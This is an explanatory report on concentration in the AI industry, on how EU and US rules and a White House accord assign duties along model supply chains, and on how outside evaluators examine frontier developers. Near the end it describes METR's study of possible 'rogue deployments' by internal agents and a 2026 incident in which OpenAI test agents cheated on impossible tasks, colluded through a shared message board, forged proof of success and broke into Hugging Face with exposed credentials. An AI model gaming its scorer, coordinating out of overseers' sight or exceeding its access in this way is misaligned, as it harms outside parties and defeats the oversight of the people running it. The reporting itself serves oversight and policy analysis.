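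Compute and hardware is the most concentrated part of the network by every measure. Its HHI of 0.054 (540 on the 10,000-point scale) is far below the American threshold, but the two are not comparable because the network includes customers and investors as well as sellers. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would raise the scores.

Links are also a poor substitute for market shares because the dataset counts the same relationship again for each month in which the press covers it. It records Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 48 months, their partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, for a total of at least 134 links between the two companies. A multibillion-dollar contract covered in only one month would count once.

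The search method also exaggerates the gap between the 36 starting companies and all others, because the 36 get their own searches every month and the others appear only if the same articles mention them. Among the 36, the limit on search results probably narrows the gaps, because OpenAI gets no more searches than Reka. The hardware results might have been quite different if the researchers had started from 36 chip companies.

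### Whether the network is becoming more concentrated

Cen and colleagues also divided the data into three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient and the top 10 percent's share fell during the first year and then rose. The reciprocal of the HHI also rose, and the researchers present all three trends as evidence of growing concentration.

But a rising reciprocal means a falling HHI, so by that measure the network became less concentrated. The researchers explain that a larger value indicates a more equal distribution. Unless they mislabelled the measure, only the other two trends support their conclusion.

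Those two trends are weak evidence because the number of companies grew steadily over the same period. In the thirty-company example, small newcomers raised both measures even though every large company lost share. Cen and colleagues conclude that the largest companies' activity is growing faster than the fringe. That could be true, but the arrival of many small companies, each mentioned in a few articles, would produce the same pattern. A better test would follow a fixed group, such as the ten most connected companies, and check whether their share of links rose.

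### Higher scores closer to the hardware

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses estimated market shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for steps throughout the AI supply chain, which makes their concentration easier to compare.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
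| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu couldn't calculate an index for AI processors because only the leader's share, 86 percent, was available. That share alone contributes 86², or about 7,400, so the index must be at least that high.

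The scores are minimums because Akimitsu squares only the shares of companies that a source names, which treats the rest of the market as a very large number of tiny companies. For cloud infrastructure, squaring and adding Synergy's late-2025 shares for the three hyperscalers (29, 20 and 13 percent) gives the score of 1,410.

The importance of scarcity and price also varies along the supply chain. Doubling the price of an essential input that makes up 1 percent of a product's cost raises that cost by only about 1 percent, but losing the input stops production. Akimitsu argues that the danger from concentrated production of minerals such as gallium, nearly all of which comes from China, is therefore a cutoff of supply. The price of finished AI processors matters a great deal because they make up a large part of a data centre's cost.

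The score for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's customers are people who like to switch between models, so the score probably makes the market look more competitive than it is. It also leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from the company that makes the model.

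Akimitsu finds much higher concentration by country than by company. Many companies can therefore compete in one layer of the industry while most of them are subject to either the US or the Chinese government. When leading models are grouped by their developers' nationality, the HHI rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

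### Which developers businesses pay

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The study classifies the market in 2026 as moderately concentrated, using an older American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated.

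Surveys and payment records of businesses give very different shares.

| Source and measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures (2025), share of business use, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, share of spending that large companies expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Ramp (2026), share of spending on tokens, week to 23 October 2026 | 60.5% | 35.1% | 1.9% |

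The first two rows come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. The expectations for 2026 come from a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of spending at the time of the survey at about 56 percent. Each firm found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Bias may be one reason, but the firms also measured different things. Menlo asked about use, while a16z asked about spending at companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

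Ramp can see actual payments because it provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 American businesses. Its token figures come from a smaller group that uses its software to track AI spending, and Ramp cautions that this group is not representative. Google's 1.9 percent is probably too low, since some companies buy its models as part of larger cloud contracts. A few heavy users also strongly affect the totals. The median business that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee a month, while the median for the top 1 percent is more than $9,500.

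The market shares in Ramp's data give an HHI of about 4,900, roughly what two equal companies would produce and more than four times Akimitsu's score for the same layer. Ramp also puts DeepSeek's share of tokens at 0.2 percent, far below the share of Chinese models on OpenRouter. Neither sample represents the world market. Ramp's is probably closer to business spending in the United States, because it records what companies pay, and a cheap model can process a lot of text without earning much.

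However, the leaders have changed places more than once. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had 51.3 percent of the spending in Ramp's sample and OpenAI had 44.2 percent. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in the share of businesses paying for its products, at 34.4 percent against 32.3 percent. S&P Global (2026) reports that by May Anthropic had also passed OpenAI in revenue, with an annual rate of $44 billion.

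Many customers pay both companies, which makes such shifts easier. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data did so early in 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. In September 43.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 55.9 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 percent must have paid both. A supplier has less power over customers who already use its rival, even in a market with only two large sellers.

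### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit the leading developers' power. If a free model is almost as good as the best paid one, an application company can download it instead of depending on a single developer.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models in the first months of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the time lag had grown slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was 5 points by 1 September. On another index that day, the four best models were closed and the next four were open.

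*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. On 3 December the delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 177 days for Ergo, from the American developer Amazon. One model from each country can't show how Chinese and American developers compare in general.

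The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, and the UK's AI institute estimates 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures compare released models, so open models are further behind the best models inside the labs.

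Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, also compares the length of task that models can complete. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's finding that the gap had widened is a good reason to doubt that they will.

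The leading developers have not yet lost many customers to rivals whose models are slightly less capable. In July Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that Chinese models had no visible effect on how many businesses paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and found no broad price cuts. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone did valuable work with open models until the summer, when that changed with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Competition may be starting to affect prices. The average price that businesses in Ramp's sample paid OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens fell by 27 percent in the four weeks to 23 October, although a shift towards the two companies' cheaper models could also explain the fall.

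### Trends by layer and gaps in the data

The cloud layer became somewhat more concentrated between late 2025 and mid-2026, as the three hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63 to 67 percent. The chip layer has the highest concentration scores, but nobody has published a series that shows whether they are rising. Even if Google's chip sales cut into NVIDIA's share, TSMC would still dominate packaging and ASML would still dominate lithography.

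The market for AI models became less concentrated between 2023 and early 2026, and this is still happening among cheap and open-weight models. Meanwhile, spending by American businesses has become concentrated on two companies. Both trends can continue if customers use cheap models for easy tasks and pay much more for the best models on hard ones.

No dataset gives an overall concentration score for the application layer. The closest is *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which calculates the HHI of model use on OpenRouter for different purposes in 2025. A few commercial developers dominated model use for translation, programming, and legal and health work. But these figures measure concentration among model developers, and there could be far more companies selling the applications.

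Use is also hard to credit to the right company. Ramp lists Cursor as a seller of models with 0.1 percent of token spending, although Cursor built its Composer models on Moonshot's. Download counts have the same problem, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* points out, and automatic software inflates them by repeatedly loading old models. None of these market shares include companies' use of open-weight models on their own machines or labs' use of unreleased models for their own research.

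The indices also measure only horizontal concentration. If three companies split each of the four layers equally, the HHI is 3,333 in every layer, whether the same three companies operate in all four layers or twelve companies operate in one each. Cen and colleagues' dataset records ownership and supply links between layers, so it could help distinguish these cases, but they have not yet used it to measure vertical integration.

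## Whom AI laws reach when models pass through several companies

Most AI laws place duties on the company that trained a model, usually only if the training took more than a set amount of computation. These rules are much harder to apply when different companies train, alter and sell a model than when one company does all the work.

### Tests and duties under four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a low threshold for "general-purpose", which is roughly more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. Providers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of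 the training data, though providers of free, open-weight models can skip most of the documentation.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The exception for open-weight models then no longer applies. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

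The EU also has the clearest rule on downstream modifiers. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original model took to train. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the EU's threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk. If the original model doesn't pose systemic risk, the new provider has to document only its own changes.

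California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers, whose revenue including that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

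California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law doesn't make developers liable for harm further down the chain of companies.

SB 53 was broader at first. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its sponsors responded to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing coverage of some models below the compute threshold, among other changes.

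New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses nearly the same definitions (New York State Assembly, 2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

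The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has no threshold and binds only the companies that signed it. In President Trump's phrase, it binds them only morally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible later laws.

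| Rule | Who has the duties | Largest penalty | Companies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | About 5 to 15 |
| California SB 53, upper tier | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Probably 5 to 8 |
| New York RAISE Act, upper tier, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably 5 to 8 |
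| White House accord | Companies that signed | None | 6 |

### Where the company counts come from

None of the three laws comes with a published list of the companies it covers. The drafters of the EU's voluntary code of practice gave the EU range in 2025 for the code's safety chapter. The lower EU tier covers many more companies. It would include most of the 47 language-model developers in the OECD's count if they sell in Europe, along with companies that make only image or video models.

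The American range is a guess. Few companies have publicly disclosed passing 10²⁶ operations, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The five model developers that signed the accord have almost certainly passed it, and they have ample revenue to qualify. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, may qualify too, as may one or two others. The actual number should soon be known, because New York's office must publish the names of large developers that file. For now, neither the act nor the state's announcement lists any company by name, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

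The accord and California's law cover similar numbers of companies, six and five to eight, but not the same ones. NVIDIA signed the accord although most of its business is chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories have since set dates, with auditors due by 31 December and standards for controls in January, but the list of signatories hasn't grown.

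### Kimi K2.5, Composer 2.5 and SpaceX

Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and SpaceX now owns Cursor. This chain shows how the tests work in practice.

Whether anybody owes anything depends on how much computation each company used, and neither Moonshot nor Cursor is known to have given the total in FLOP. A rough estimate is possible. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and uses 32 billion of its parameters for each one. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so

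6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and any later pretraining, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president quoted in Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, put the base model's share of Composer 2's computation at about a quarter. If so, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The table assumes that Composer 2.5 had a similar split.

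| Step | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 (about 3 × 10²⁴) | Moonshot, in the lower tier | Nobody | Nobody |
| Cursor sells Composer 2.5 (about 1.2 × 10²⁵) | Cursor, probably in the systemic-risk tier | Nobody | Nobody |
| SpaceX buys Cursor | Cursor, now under SpaceX's control | Nobody for Composer 2.5, SpaceX for Grok | SpaceX |
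| SpaceX and Cursor train a new model above 10²⁶ | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |

In Europe, Moonshot must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It probably has few other duties while it stays in the lower tier. Its licence requires large commercial users to credit the model, a condition the guidelines seem to allow in a free licence. If Moonshot had clearly excluded Europe from its release, the company that brought the model there would count as its provider.

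Cursor used about nine times the computation at which a company that modifies a model counts as a provider, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change this result. Such an error could change the systemic-risk result, because the total is only about 20 percent above the EU's threshold. Cursor could also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but that would be hard to win because Composer started from a general model and takes instructions in ordinary language.

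In California, no company in the chain has any duties for Composer 2.5, because the model's estimated total compute is about an eighth of the state's threshold. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put Cursor's revenue near $2.6 billion a year, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test.

SpaceX is almost certainly a large frontier developer because of its Grok models, and it must have a framework for them. But that framework has to cover only frontier models, and the purchase did not make Composer 2.5 one. The accord might cover Composer 2.5 through SpaceX's signature, depending on whether SpaceX decides to treat it as a frontier model.

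This may be temporary. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, so Cursor may soon stop depending on Moonshot. If one of those models takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a single corporate group will have all the legal duties for it.

None of these four rules imposes obligations on Fireworks AI for hosting the model for Cursor, or on the cloud companies for supplying the processors. The rules cover compute suppliers only if they also train models or, like NVIDIA, volunteer.

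Only a private licence required Cursor to name its supplier prominently. Kimi's licence requires credit from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Vibecoded puts Cursor's revenue in February 2026 at roughly $167 million a month, yet Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had authorized their partnership, though, and a company can always waive its own licence terms. The EU rule is harder to waive, and the Commission's template for the training-data summary calls for a modifier that has become a provider to name the model it started from.

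### A frontier model without a frontier developer

Under California's definitions, a frontier model built by several companies could have no frontier developer. A model counts as a frontier model if its original training and later modifications together exceed 10²⁶ operations, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself.

Suppose one company trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it, and an unrelated company uses another 0.6 × 10²⁶ to improve it. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither company passed the 10²⁶ threshold on its own, so nobody has to publish a report on the model or notify the state of an incident. In the EU, the second company would be a provider, because it used as much computation as the original training and the threshold is one third of that.

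The California legislature can hardly have meant to count a supplier's training compute toward the total of a company that modifies its model. The text could be read that way, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run. But under that reading, anyone who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a large open-weight model would become a frontier developer, and the legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

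New York's version may close part of the gap because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. The California chapter has no such definition. New York could therefore treat two separate companies that train a model together, as SpaceX and Cursor did with Grok 4.5, as one developer. That would bring some quasi-integration within the law. New York couldn't easily do the same when someone downloads and modifies a model without working with its developer.

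Neither the EU nor the American approach deals well with small but important changes to a model. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than a third of the computation used to train it, so whoever does it becomes neither a provider nor a frontier developer. A regulator could fix this only by testing how the modified model behaves or by restricting what modifiers may do, however small the change.

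California at least plans to revisit its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. The estimate for Composer 2 relies on a vendor's blog and an executive's social media post, which are a weak basis for enforcement.

### Whether a chain of suppliers dissolves responsibility

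Some legal scholars see a more fundamental problem than thresholds. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that runs from the developer of a model, through one or more companies that adapt it, to a professional user such as a bank. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Regulation normally holds a company responsible on the assumption that it can foresee and control a risk, but no single company in this chain can do both for the whole product.

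Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk that a supplier built in. Each needs a different remedy.

- **The supplier knows and doesn't tell.** The likely motive is commercial confidentiality. A law can override this by requiring disclosure, as the EU does when it makes providers inform the companies that build on their models.
- **The supplier doesn't know either.** Disclosure is useless here, and somebody has to test for the risk.
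- **The risk arises from the combination.** Two components can each be fine until a third company joins them. Only a test of the finished product can find this, so the duty to test belongs with whoever sells or uses it.

Risks that arise from the combination of several companies' work are the hardest to dismiss. *AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins and colleagues, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on a dataset without knowing that the original developer had already used the same data. The finished model can then be overconfident about the cases in the shared data. Every company has honoured its contracts, and none knows to look for the problem.

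Lawyers and sociologists call this pattern the "many hands" problem, because with enough contributors each can plausibly blame another. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask what a harmed person could get, and distinguish stopping the harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. If Composer 2.5 had turned out to write insecure code in some situation, Cursor could have stopped the harm by withdrawing the model. Repair might have been harder if the fault came from Moonshot's training data, which Cursor didn't have. A customer seeking compensation would have had a contract with Cursor but not with Moonshot.

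New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, which makes it a little easier to shift blame. That is fair to a developer whose model a stranger has altered, but a victim may have to work out the whole chain of companies before a claim can progress.

The usual reply is that the law can make one company answer for everything, as the FDA does with the sponsor of a drug trial. European data protection law goes further. If several companies are responsible for the same unlawful handling of someone's data, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and that company then has to pursue the others for their shares. The victim doesn't need to understand the supply chain, and the companies have a strong reason to settle responsibility in their contracts beforehand.

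Reed and colleagues think that giving one party every duty would be unfair, because it would be liable for things it can't know or control. They would still hold the user, a bank in their example, primarily responsible, but its suppliers would take on duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI to banks and would be one of those suppliers, helped pay for the research. Their position therefore differs from the single-party view mainly on what suppliers should owe, and to whom.

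How well this works in practice depends on whether the accountable company can get the information it needs from its suppliers. A drug sponsor can refuse to use a manufacturer that won't open its records. Cursor had a commercial partnership with Moonshot and could have asked for test results as part of the deal. A company that downloads an open-weight model has no contract to negotiate and often nobody to ask, though it can pick a different model or test the one it has. Even then, making the final seller responsible seems the better rule, because it is the only company that can examine the finished product, but it will sometimes have to answer for faults it had no good way of finding.

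### What compliance costs do to company size

Safety rules also affect which companies remain to be regulated. Much compliance work costs about the same for a large developer as for a small one. If writing a framework, running assessments and reporting incidents cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. On this argument, strict rules drive small developers out of the market or into deals with large ones.

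The American laws are designed to prevent this, and probably do. Under the original revenue threshold of $100 million, the same $5 million could have been 5 percent of a developer's revenue. Raising the threshold to $500 million removed the worst cases. Developers below it still have to publish model reports and notify the state of incidents, but this is little work compared with a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

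The EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue test, so a modest company like Cursor before its growth in 2025 would face the same duties as Google if its model passed the threshold. A company that modifies another's model can avoid these duties by using less than a third of the computation used to train the original. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to modify other companies' models only lightly, which favours specialization at the model layer. No one has yet shown that a company changed its plans for this reason.

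If a large company buys a small frontier developer, the developer will move into the upper tier in both states, because each law counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own. Meeting the upper tier's requirements adds to the cost of integrating, but the amount is trivial for any buyer able to afford the developer.

Fixed fines matter least to the largest companies. California's maximum of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. New York fines a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure, or $365,000 a year. Of the three, only the European maximum could change a large developer's decision by itself, because it rises with the company's size. The American laws rely more on publicity and on the risk of being caught in a false statement.

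New York's disclosure rule may prove more useful to overseers than its fines. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires a developer to file again whenever a frontier model changes owner, so the state would learn of a purchase like Cursor's if the target had such a model. Private companies must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which should reveal some quasi-integration, such as Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI. Publicly traded companies, however, have to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Amazon and Google would probably have appeared in Anthropic's filing before Anthropic went public in November, but they needn't appear now. Securities filings fill part of this gap.

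### Merger control and the deals it misses

Competition authorities can stop a company from expanding into another layer of the AI industry through an acquisition. The clearest case is NVIDIA's 2020 agreement to buy Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, including NVIDIA's rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that NVIDIA could use Arm's designs against its competitors, and NVIDIA abandoned it two months later.

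Authorities have been much less active against deals involving models and applications. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which IDC called the largest AI software deal ever, closed 59 days after SpaceX exercised its option. In-depth American merger investigations usually take most of a year, so the deal almost certainly didn't face one. Authorities had reasonable grounds to let it through, since Cursor had at least four large rivals that train their own models.

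Quasi-integration is harder for merger law to reach because it may not involve a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at several such arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff and licenses its technology | A merger in substance, cleared in September 2024 |
| Amazon invests in Anthropic | Outside its powers, because Anthropic was too small in the UK (September 2024) |
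| Google invests in Anthropic | Not a merger, because Google had no material influence (November 2024) |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Not a new merger, because Microsoft had influence but not control (March 2025) |

The Inflection decision shows that an authority can treat a hiring deal as a merger. The other decisions show how much a supplier can invest without legally becoming an owner. A large company that expects authorities to object to an acquisition therefore has a reason to choose a long contract and a minority stake, which leaves an overseer with two companies to examine instead of one. Competition authorities have no mandate to consider this effect on oversight when they review a deal, because their test is whether reduced competition will harm customers.

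### Antitrust law and safety agreements

Companies in the same layer could break American antitrust law by agreeing on safety limits. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions aren't a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

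On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

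The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. They need to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that companies behaving alike isn't enough to suggest one. A joint promise to delay the next model would be much easier to challenge, because it would directly limit what customers can buy. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon carries far less legal risk, since each company remains free to decide what to sell.

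The accord falls somewhere between. Eleven days after the suit, the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. A standard for how to monitor a model is probably legally safe, but one that barred models above a certain ability would look more like a limit on output. The White House's encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect the companies, because American courts have long held that informal approval from officials confers no immunity. Congress could grant an exemption, but most of the antitrust specialists consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one and welcomed guidance from regulators instead.

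Vertical integration avoids part of this difficulty. Since a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary have counted as one company in antitrust conspiracy cases, so agreements between them can't be treated as a conspiracy. SpaceX can now impose a single safety policy on Grok and on the editor that Cursor built. For the GPT-6 models in the same editor, it has to negotiate with OpenAI, which is both its supplier and its competitor, and any promise about what either company will release could be used as evidence in court.

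## How safety auditors work with integrated and specialized companies

American AI rules rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. A few auditors and government testers check some of those reports, but only with the developers' consent.

### Who examines frontier developers now

METR, the best-known outside examiner, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. It has run trial assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its website lists 27 technical staff. METR sometimes works with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

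The main American government tester of AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Tom's Hardware reports that the centre also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among these five companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not only what it refuses to do.

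The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. If it began in 2024, it averaged about two a month. The OECD counted 453 language models on sale that April, so the centre could have assessed at most about 9 percent of them, though most of the rest are far from the frontier.

| Examination | Company | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot on internal AI agents | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Covered four weeks in February and March 2026 | Best internal models and confidential information on how each company used and monitored them |
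| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic | Three weeks, one person | Some of the systems that watch and secure internal agents |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Six days on site, three people | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts |

The pilot was the broadest of the three. METR asked whether agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable models and their written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with each on which confidential facts could be made public, and then published one report on all four. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut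 down. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What the accord requires by the end of 2026

The White House accord is supposed to put an auditor in each of the six companies that signed it. According to Stan, by 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December auditor requirement just by signing a contract.

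The job is also narrower than METR's. Mascellino explains that the auditor, or evaluator, assesses whether the company's own controls are working and reports the findings to a committee of the company's board. Cloud companies commission similar reports on their own security, but those follow criteria that accountants agreed on long ago. The first AI auditors may start work a month before their clients have minimum standards to be audited against.

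### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted itself.

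*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the breach.

1. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these looked for ways to cheat.
2. They noticed one another through Artifactory and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.
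3. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the code that counted as proof of success. But they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they went looking for details of the scorer.
4. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, which the agents had reached through an unknown flaw in Artifactory.
5. On 11 July the agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run their code, and then spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part.

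Other companies were involved without knowing it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the agents launched the attack from an unsecured service run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI also said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services.

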